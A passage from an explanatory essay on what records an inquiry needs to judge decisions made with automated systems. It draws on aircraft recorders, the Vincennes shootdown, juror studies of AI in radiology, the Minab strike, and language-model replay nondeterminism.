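Pilots' unions have long opposed the recorders. In April 2021, FlightGlobal reported that the Air Line Pilots Association regarded them as an invasion of privacy and feared that people would misuse the recordings. The union also argued that investigators could draw the wrong conclusions from the images. It preferred to spend the money on recording more and better data. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told FlightGlobal that it encouraged voluntary use but would not require the recorders until the industry had dealt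 more fully with privacy and security. NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* also lists cost among the FAA's reasons for not requiring them.

The worry about misinterpretation is more convincing for images of people than for images of instruments. A pilot's posture can mean many things, but a speed of 270 knots on a display is hard to misread. When the FAA tested a camera in one of its own aircraft, investigators used the images to obtain more than 50 kinds of data equivalent to those on the flight data recorder, although the test also revealed weaknesses. The union's preference for better data is compatible with much of what the BEA wanted, since a data recorder can store the right-hand values without a camera. By 2021 the FAA was helping to define recorders that would capture only displays or switch positions and so intrude less on pilots.

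In March 2026, after more than two decades of recommendations, Canada's TSB closed its file on cockpit image recorders, noting that no major aviation authority had made them mandatory for large passenger aircraft. An FAA committee had recognised their value to investigators in an interim report in January 2025. It also wanted legal protection against the use of the images in criminal or disciplinary proceedings, and was concerned about crashes in countries that might not provide it. The TSB still thinks the recorders would substantially improve investigations, but considers the remaining risk low because investigators have other recorded information.

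That view is reasonable for an airliner that records 1,300 kinds of data, and the BEA was able to explain most of what happened on Flight 447. A hospital that had logged only a score and a time would have much less evidence. But it could save the text its software displayed without filming the nurse. It would still have to protect that record from alteration and misuse.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

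On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and the comments of the senior officers who reviewed it. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had recorded its data on magnetic tape. Fogarty's team used the tapes to establish the aircraft's position and height second by second, which buttons many of the operators had pressed, and what information their consoles had made available.

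According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, he heard the crew member responsible for tactical information repeatedly report that it was descending. Three others on watch also believed this, though perhaps not independently. Without the tapes, an inquiry would have had four crew members saying that the aircraft was descending when it was in fact climbing.

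The error had already reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first announced that the aircraft was diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

General George Crist, who reviewed the report before Crowe did, concluded from the tapes that the mistake had occurred between the display and the crew. A small readout at the console of the crew member who reported the descent would have shown the height rising. The captain's air defence adviser also had a readout directly in front of him. He passed on the report without checking it, and later told the investigators that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

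The captain, by contrast, was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screen he was using was focused on them too. For the aircraft he relied on what his adviser told him. Crist judged that the captain had made the correct decision on the facts available to him in the time he had. It would have been unfair to judge him as if he had seen the tapes. The second step of the argument about the nurse uses the same reasoning.

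The same reasoning can also be too narrow, because a record of what someone saw in the final minute is little help in judging the decisions that led up to it. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that some naval officers thought the captain's aggressiveness had put him in that situation. He had taken the cruiser into Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats. A nearby frigate, the Sides, also had the airliner on its radar, and its commander judged that it was civilian because it was climbing steadily and emitting no military radar signals. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

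### A correct answer about the wrong aircraft

Crist attributed the false reports to fatigue and stress. He cited a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit. Crowe was less satisfied, calling the misreading of the height the most puzzling mistake of all and acknowledging that the investigation had failed to reconcile it with the data.

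Cox describes another possible cause. The ship's computer gave each aircraft a track number, and the captain asked for an update on track 4474, which he believed was the approaching aircraft. He was told, correctly, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. But by then the computer had adopted the frigate's number for the airliner, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending towards its carrier.

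Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, also found support for a mix-up of track numbers. Dotterway compared the ship's data with the witnesses' recollections and concluded that the main failure was confusing two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than the official investigators had thought.

Dotterway had only unclassified material and relied partly on interviews with the captain, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that did not depend on his crew misreading a display. The two explanations are also compatible, since a track number mix-up could have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, and stress could have stopped people from checking it. But the mix-up, unlike stress alone, explains how a crew member could read a display correctly and still report a descent.

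The identification of the aircraft as an F-14 probably involved a similar error. Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military identification signal and attributed it to the airliner, but it may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He had set the equipment to listen at the distance of the airport. It did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, so he would have had to adjust it by hand as the airliner approached.

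The tapes were excellent evidence of the airliner's height, but that was never the difficult question. To settle the dispute over track numbers, the investigators would have needed to know exactly what the captain and his advisers had selected and seen on their display system, and they could not extract its data.

In a hospital, the equivalent would be a nurse who searches for "Smith" and opens the wrong Smith's file. The screen correctly shows that patient's amber label. A record of only the label and the time would not show the mistake, so an inquiry also needs to know which patient the label belonged to and what the nurse had searched for.

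### Whether the person read the screen

A record of a screen can prove that information was available, but not that anyone took it in. On Flight 447, a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Another alarm had been sounding almost continuously, and the BEA could not rule out that the pilots had failed to identify the stall warning. It was also unsure whether they had noticed the flight director bars disappearing and coming back.

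In the triage case, a log might prove that "amber" appeared on the screen at 14:05. If the nurse then clicked "acknowledge", this would prove only that the nurse clicked. An action that depended on the content, such as writing "amber, can wait" in the notes, would be better evidence that the nurse had read it.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the person read the output. Crist gave the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate, when he could have checked by glancing at his own readout. If the nurse had a duty to check the label before sending anyone home, an inquiry may need to know only that the label was there.

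But Crowe, who had the same facts, thought the adviser's conduct was not culpable and recommended withdrawing the letter. The Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, agreed to withdraw it. He said that so much publicity kept it from serving as the private, non-punitive letter it was meant to be, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. All three men started from the same record of the display, but it did not establish what standard they should apply.

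They also disagreed about whether the false report made a difference. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. The tapes could not resolve this. Likewise, in the triage case, proof that the nurse saw "amber" would not establish that the nurse would have kept the patient in the department if the screen had shown "red".

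### When the record makes the system look too good

A record of the screen does not establish whether the output was wrong, or why. "Amber" looks the same whether the cause was a mistyped temperature, a faulty model or a badly chosen boundary. An investigator still needs the inputs and the preserved model to check for an error and find its cause, and the patient's medical history to judge whether the label was appropriate.

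The record may also lead people to clear the system too easily. In early August 1988, before the Pentagon released Fogarty's report, an unnamed official told reporters, "There were no problems with Aegis" (Los Angeles Times, *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing*). The report also found that the system had worked exceptionally well. Aegis had measured the airliner's height correctly and made it available to the crew, so the mistake looked purely human.

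The Aegis system could do everything its designers intended and still be hard to use. The large screens in front of the captain and his advisers could not show an aircraft's height in real time, so anyone checking it had to look at a small readout. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but in the same document he recommended improving the design. He wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also wanted the most important information separated from the rest, so that they would not have to look back and forth between displays.

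The evidence that moved suspicion from the radar to the crew therefore also exposed a fault in the display. Finding that fault depended on someone asking how easily the crew could have found the height, as well as whether the display showed it. The BEA did the same for Flight 447, and asked Europe's aviation regulator to have the flight director redesigned so that its bars either disappear or give the right advice during a stall warning. It also asked the regulator to consider a dedicated warning for the kind of fault that the computers had detected but not clearly reported.

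To distinguish poor design from poor performance, the BEA also asked whether a different crew in the same situation would probably have responded in the same way. It looked at other flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising and found that those crews had not carried out the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed either. Crews had also often doubted the stall warning. The pilots of Flight 447 were not unusual in these respects, which made their training and instruments a more likely source of the problem.

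A hospital could do something similar. Suppose the nurse's screen had included the line "check temperature" in small grey type below the amber label. The saved screen would prove that the warning was there. But the inquiry could show the same screen to 20 other triage nurses during a busy simulated shift. If 17 of them missed the line, it would be hard to argue that the system had properly warned the nurse.

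## Does the record show whether the person was at fault?

Suppose the triage nurse's screen had shown "red", but the nurse examined the patient, disagreed and sent the patient home. A saved copy of the screen would prove that the nurse overruled a correct warning. It wouldn't prove negligence, because a careful nurse can have good reasons to disagree with a machine and still be wrong. Whoever judges the nurse also has to decide how much weight the warning deserved, and experiments suggest that people find this difficult.

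### How mock jurors treat a machine's warning

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues tested how an AI system's findings affect whether people blame a radiologist for a missed diagnosis. The 1,334 US adults in the study read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A control group read nothing about AI. The other four groups learned whether an AI system had flagged the abnormality, and two of them also learned how often the system was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the proportion of each group that sided with the patient.

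| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged the abnormality, and 50% of its warnings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share of participants who found against the radiologist from 56.3% to 72.9%, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. When the AI also missed the bleed, this did not significantly protect the radiologist unless participants knew how rarely its all-clears were wrong. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls the increase an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything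 right. Telling participants the AI's rate of false alarms removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case but only slightly reduced it in the cancer case.

Participants may have become too lenient when they learned about the false alarms. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, 176 of 3,902 examinations in an emergency radiology department showed a brain bleed, or about one in 22. If half of a system's warnings are false alarms, a warning in a department like that one would raise the chance of a bleed from one in 22 to one in two. That is a strong reason to look again, but a juror who hears "wrong half the time" could easily dismiss the warning as no better than a guess.

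In the same study, two radiologists missed the same eight of the 176 bleeds, and at least one AI system flagged each of those eight. If other competent radiologists would probably have missed a particular bleed too, missing it is weak evidence of carelessness, even if an AI system found it.

Doctors judging another doctor's decision can also be influenced by what a machine recommended. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 2,808 people, including 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts commonly leave the decision to a jury. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, either following or rejecting an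 AI system's advice. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

Two of the three groups rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended that dose than if it had recommended the standard one, even though the treatment and the harm were the same in both versions. The average ratings were about 6.1 and 5.3 among German physicians, and 5.2 and 4.7 among US laypeople. German laypeople made almost no distinction.

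These were short written scenarios, and a real trial would include expert witnesses and much more detail. But an inquiry that receives a record of the output the person was shown should expect that record to strongly affect people's judgement. The inquiry should ask for the error rate of that kind of output at the same time, and have someone explain what the rate means.

### When the person saw the output

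In a follow-up study in Nature Health, Bernstein's team gave 282 people one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still reported no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the warning. In the other, the radiologist first read it without the AI, then read it again after the warning.

According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The second figure is close to the first study's result without AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give about 41%.

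The experiment changed both the number of readings and whether one of them came before the warning, so it can't establish whether participants valued the independent first opinion or just the extra effort. A file containing only the AI's warning and the radiologist's final report would leave out whichever of these mattered to them. The log also needs to record when the radiologist opened the scan and reached a first opinion, when the warning appeared, and when the radiologist signed the report.

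Timing matters even more when several people handle the same case. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a hospital where trainee doctors writing preliminary reports on brain scans could see the AI's results during the day but not after midnight. A senior radiologist took the results into account the next morning. Someone who later found the AI's warning and a night-time report of "no bleed" in the same file could wrongly conclude that the trainee had ignored the warning.

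Hospitals could routinely record the doctor's first opinion. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, six intensive-care doctors recorded their own reading of each X-ray before seeing the AI's result, and a final reading afterwards. Recording both readings preserves evidence of whether the AI's output changed the doctor's mind, but it takes longer, as Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). A hospital interested only in its legal position might accept a first reading that lasts three seconds, so the log should include how long each reading took.

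### Automation bias

If the nurse followed a wrong "amber" label, a record of the screen can't show whether the nurse agreed with it after a careful examination or accepted it without much thought. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

Automation bias can be large even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

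These radiologists could usually classify such cases correctly, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain their errors. If most specialists make the same mistake after seeing the same wrong suggestion, investigators have reason to examine how the hospital presented the suggestion as well as the person who followed it.

Keeping a record may add to the pressure to agree with the AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a small pilot study by Bernstein's group, radiologists read chest X-rays with results they believed came from AI. Wrong results led them to make errors they had not made without AI. They raised fewer false alarms when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result than when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. One plausible reason is that they did not want the file to show they had dismissed a correct warning.

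Grayson Baird, who worked on the juror studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because of the legal consequences if they are wrong, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. This is a real objection to relying on records of what the AI showed the doctor. If a hospital keeps the AI's warning but not the doctor's reasons for rejecting it, agreeing is safer for the doctor, whether or not it is better for the patient.

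### Whether an explanation on the screen helps

An inquiry may be wrong to expect more of a nurse whose screen displayed an explanation beside the label, because the explanation may not have made errors easier to catch. In an early Microsoft Research experiment, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. For unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, those who could see the model's calculations were more likely to defer to its prediction than those who couldn't, according to Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021).

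Later work with clinicians found little benefit from explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case descriptions. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model's predictions came with heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be chance.

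In the pilot study by Bernstein's group, drawing a box around the suspicious area reduced the errors that radiologists made when the AI was wrong. The box may have worked better than an explanation of the model because it gave radiologists a specific place to inspect. Similarly, the most useful thing on the triage screen might have been the line "temperature entered: 37.9". The nurse could have compared that with the thermometer, but would have had no way to check a list of the model's most important inputs.

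A saved explanation is therefore poor evidence that a careful nurse would have spotted the error. A simulated shift with other nurses would be better evidence if it included some wrong labels.

### What a fair judgement of the reviewer needs

A reviewer can stop a bad output only if they have a realistic chance to notice it and the power to act on it. Most of the evidence on whether they had both comes from the organisation's own records, and little of it appears on the screen. In the triage case, an inquiry might find the following.

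| Condition | Where to look | What an inquiry might find |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Times at which the nurse opened and closed each record | The nurse had this patient's record open for 40 seconds |
| Workload | Staff rota and waiting list | One nurse was doing the work of two, with 31 patients waiting |
| Training | Course materials and attendance | The course never explained that "amber" patients must stay in the department |
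| Authority to refuse | Written rules and software permissions | The nurse could change a label only with a doctor's approval |
| Treatment of earlier refusals | Log of changed labels and later decisions | Doctors reversed 18 of the last 20 changes that nurses made |

These findings need interpretation. Forty seconds may be enough for a sprained ankle. By reversing 18 of the nurses' 20 changes, the doctors may have taught them that objecting was pointless. But the nurses may also have been wrong all 18 times, and only the patients' outcomes could show whether they were. An inquiry should also find out what happened to nurses who objected, because a formal power to refuse is worth little if using it leads to a reprimand.

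The overall refusal rate can mislead too. If a model is right about 94% of patients, a perfect reviewer would accept 94% of its labels, so frequent agreement isn't proof of automation bias. A better measure compares refusals with known errors. If nurses raised only 30 labels while the updated triage model rated about 300 patients too low, they caught at most a tenth of those errors. The nurse's failure to catch this one would be typical of review at the hospital, and the inquiry would have to ask why the hospital relied on that review.

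### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that after an accident in a complex automated system, blame tends to fall on a human operator who had only limited control over what happened. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility and so protects the technological system and its reputation. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

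Operators can still be at fault under this argument. The point is that many people and machines share control, which doesn't fit ideas of responsibility based on one person being in charge. Many radiologists already expect to be held responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm from an AI system's output, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

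One reply to Elish is that good records can protect the operator. If the hospital's records prove that the nurse had 40 seconds, no relevant training and a misleading label, the nurse is in a much better position than if the inquiry has only the nurse's word. The double-reading experiment supports this reply, because participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when there was evidence of an independent first opinion.

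The records that are easiest to keep may count against the person who used the system. Software automatically stores who clicked "acknowledge" and when, but not the meeting where managers decided to run triage with one nurse. An inquiry that receives only the click log will find only the nurse's name. Records of what the display showed protect the person who used it only if the organisation also keeps records of the working conditions it created, and the inquiry asks for both.

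### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given a higher death toll. As of June, the US had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, although it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby military base, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026).

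The school stood on land that had once been part of that base, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards used. Satellite images in The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database still listed the site as military.

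US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked at once and could have prepared targets beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether targets are legitimate.

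Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, summarised by EconoTimes, relies on people involved in the inquiry. They said that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, and that some military staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

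News outlets have assigned the blame in opposite ways in their headlines. In March, the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In September, International Business Times UK published *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), although the article's summary listed old intelligence and reduced staffing alongside reliance on Maven. The reported facts conflict much less than the headlines. A recommendation can be wrong because a database is out of date, and people can still be at fault for trusting that recommendation.

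Published figures on Maven's accuracy don't help much here, because the reported error at Minab was an old classification in a database. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, but neither figure measures how often old classifications are wrong.

Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing the company's focus on civilian protection. Maven also reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude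 was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

The fact that a human made the final decision doesn't establish what that person knew. Semafor reported that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But CNN's sources described warnings inside the military's target-development platform that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if some of the people involved knew about the warnings and others didn't.

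None of the published accounts establishes what information the officers who approved this strike saw. An officer who saw only the label "Revolutionary Guards facility" is in a very different position from one who approved the strike despite a warning beside that label to check it again. If nearly every target carried such a warning, an officer could have learned to ignore them, and more of the responsibility would lie with whoever decided to proceed with a list that had so many. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional check of the underlying intelligence that The Decoder describes.

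The Pentagon's investigators may know the answers, because they interviewed service members involved in the strike. An initial report reached US Central Command in April, but CNN's sources told Cohen that only a handful of officers could see the results of the interviews. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor.

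## What must be kept to reconstruct a decision, and what makes the record trustworthy?

If the hospital didn't save what its triage model computed, an investigator can usually recover it by running the model again, provided it is a conventional model that turns a table of measurements into a score. The same model file, run on the same inputs with the same software, should give 0.62 again. But a language model run again a year later could produce "red" where it once produced "amber", even if nobody had tampered with anything.

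### Why the same request can produce a different output

Often the request is not really the same. The supplier may have replaced the model, or the hospital's IT staff may have reworded the system prompt. If the model retrieves local guidelines or patient records, those may have changed too. Jankov and Piernot say that companies' logs often omit the prompt and the retrieved documents, so an investigator may be unable to tell whether either has changed.

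Random sampling is another cause. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "amber" has a probability of 70% and "red" 30%, about three runs in ten will produce "red". Engineers can make the picks repeatable by saving the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. They can also set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so the software always picks the most probable token. Customers who rent a model may not have these options. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the latest version of the interface between customers' software and the company's models rejects any request that sets a temperature.

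Outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changing order to batching. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A patient's label can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed makes only the random sampling repeatable. Removing the numerical differences requires batch-invariant software, which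 computes each request the same way whatever else is in the batch.

Mahale describes the lab's own test, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero produced 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

These numerical differences are usually tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but have a negligible effect on those with a probability near 0 or 1. If the model was almost certain to write "amber" for this patient, a replay will probably produce "amber" too. Close decisions are the hardest to reproduce, and people have most reason to dispute them.

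### How often replays differ

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models, each through two routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud company's. The models had to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement and quote their evidence. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days, using the most repeatable settings each service accepted. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and route, the judgement changed for at least one prompt.

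Some of the results from the first day are below. Each figure is the number of prompts, out of 70, for which at least one of the five runs differed.

| Model and route | Label | Passages cited as evidence | Any part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
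| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide whether a study had used enough meters and measurements. It answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. An investigator who ran it only once could have received any of these answers.

The evidence also changed more often than the label, so a replay that returns "amber" may give different reasons from the ones the nurse read. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave consistent labels within each day, but a few changed overnight under the same model name, which a test on a single afternoon would not have shown.

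Five identical runs are weak evidence of stability. If each run had a 45% chance of differing from the usual answer, all five would still match it about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). For 100 runs to all match that often, the chance of differing would have to be about 3% per run.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had a model rank ten candidate answers and repeated 100 identical requests the next day. The ranking changed in 22, although the model name and all other identifying information the provider returned stayed the same. In a later test, repeats on the same day agreed about as often as repeats on different days (80.5% and 80.0%), so replaying the request promptly would not have solved the problem. Ranking ten candidates is a strict test because a single swap counts as a difference. The top candidate stayed the same about 95% of the time, which is probably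 a better guide to how stable a single triage label would be.

Running the model on one's own computers helps, but the two studies differ on how much. With batch-invariant software, all 700 of Suzuki's outputs were identical, even when eight senders used the server at once. Turning batch invariance off under that load changed the text for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label for five. On Zhu and Zhang's server, which also used batch-invariant software, rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet but only 89.3% when it was busy. A hospital would have to test its own server under a realistic load before relying on batch invariance.

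Reconstructing a decision would also require keeping the same model of graphics processor. When Suzuki moved a complete document-assessment system to a different model, 34 of its 776 labels changed.

A replay can produce a different label from the original, so a replay that produces "red" doesn't prove that a log recording "amber" is wrong. An inquiry therefore needs a copy of the original output, saved at the time. Replays are more useful for finding out how the model tends to respond when the investigator corrects the temperature.

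### How long providers keep models and data

A provider may retire a model before anyone asks to replay a decision it made. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised versions, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Customised versions of OpenAI's models become unavailable when the model they are based on shuts down.

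A developer may keep a model after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make old models available again. OpenAI says it can sometimes provide dedicated access after a shutdown. An inquiry could ask either company for access, but a hospital can't assume the company will agree.

Providers also delete what customers send them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, where it must store them for 30 days. Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company's standard practice is to delete data within 30 days. Material flagged by its safety systems can be kept for up to two years. OpenAI generally keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have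 their content left out of them.

Providers disagree about whether even this much storage is necessary. OpenAI is testing a way to detect misuse across related requests without keeping the content, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are both meant to prevent misuse, not to preserve evidence for a customer's inquiry. If the family complains after three months, the provider will probably have nothing left, so the hospital has to keep its own copy.

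That copy should include the system prompt. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the prompts into their own software. A customer that did not could have lost the instructions behind its earlier decisions.

### Which step caused the outcome?

Some AI systems, called agents, take several steps before they produce a decision. They may look up a record, consult other software and then act. To find out which step was responsible for an outcome, an investigator might redo one step, let the later ones run again and see how the outcome changes. Mahale devised a four-step example, adapted below to triage, in which this test gives a misleading answer.

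1. The agent writes a status message, which affects nothing.
2. It retrieves a note from the patient's file. The note is either reassuring (1) or worrying (0), with equal probability.
3. It chooses a page template, which affects nothing.
4. It recommends that the patient wait (1) or see a doctor at once (0). It follows the note with a probability of 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome score is half the value of the note plus half the value of the recommendation. In the original run, the note was reassuring and the agent recommended waiting, so the score was 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

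Suppose the investigator redoes the retrieval and lets the recommendation run again with fresh randomness. The note is now reassuring in half the runs, and in those runs the recommendation is to wait. The average score falls by 0.50, to 0.50. Redoing the status message also gives −0.50, because the retrieval comes later and runs again too. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the retrieval, which was decisive, from the status message, which had no influence.

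Reusing the original random draws in the later steps fixes this. Redoing the status message then leads to the same note and recommendation, so the score does not change. Redoing the retrieval still lowers the average score by 0.50, because the recommendation depends on which note is retrieved.

| Step redone | Change in score with fresh randomness afterwards | Change in score with the original randomness afterwards |
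|---|---|---|
| Status message | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Template | −0.05 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The −0.05 arises because the note is already fixed at 1 and a new recommendation follows it nine times in ten, so the average is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Even the better method fails on about one run in ten, when the original random draw made the agent contradict the note. Suppose the note was reassuring but the agent recommended seeing a doctor at once, so the score was 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. If the investigator swaps in a worrying note and reuses the same draw, the agent contradicts that note too and recommends waiting. The score is then 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before, so the decisive step appears to have had no effect.

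The note had two effects on the score, and they cancelled out. If the investigator holds the recommendation fixed and redoes only the retrieval, the score falls by 0.25 on average. The cancellation is exact only because the note and the recommendation have equal weight, which Mahale kept as the worst case for the method. Nobody has yet tried the method on a working agent, so we don't know how often this would happen in practice. Still, a result of zero doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

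Before anyone can say which step caused an outcome, then, the log must hold:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier outputs each one used
- the full input and output of every step
- the random draws, or what the software needs to regenerate them
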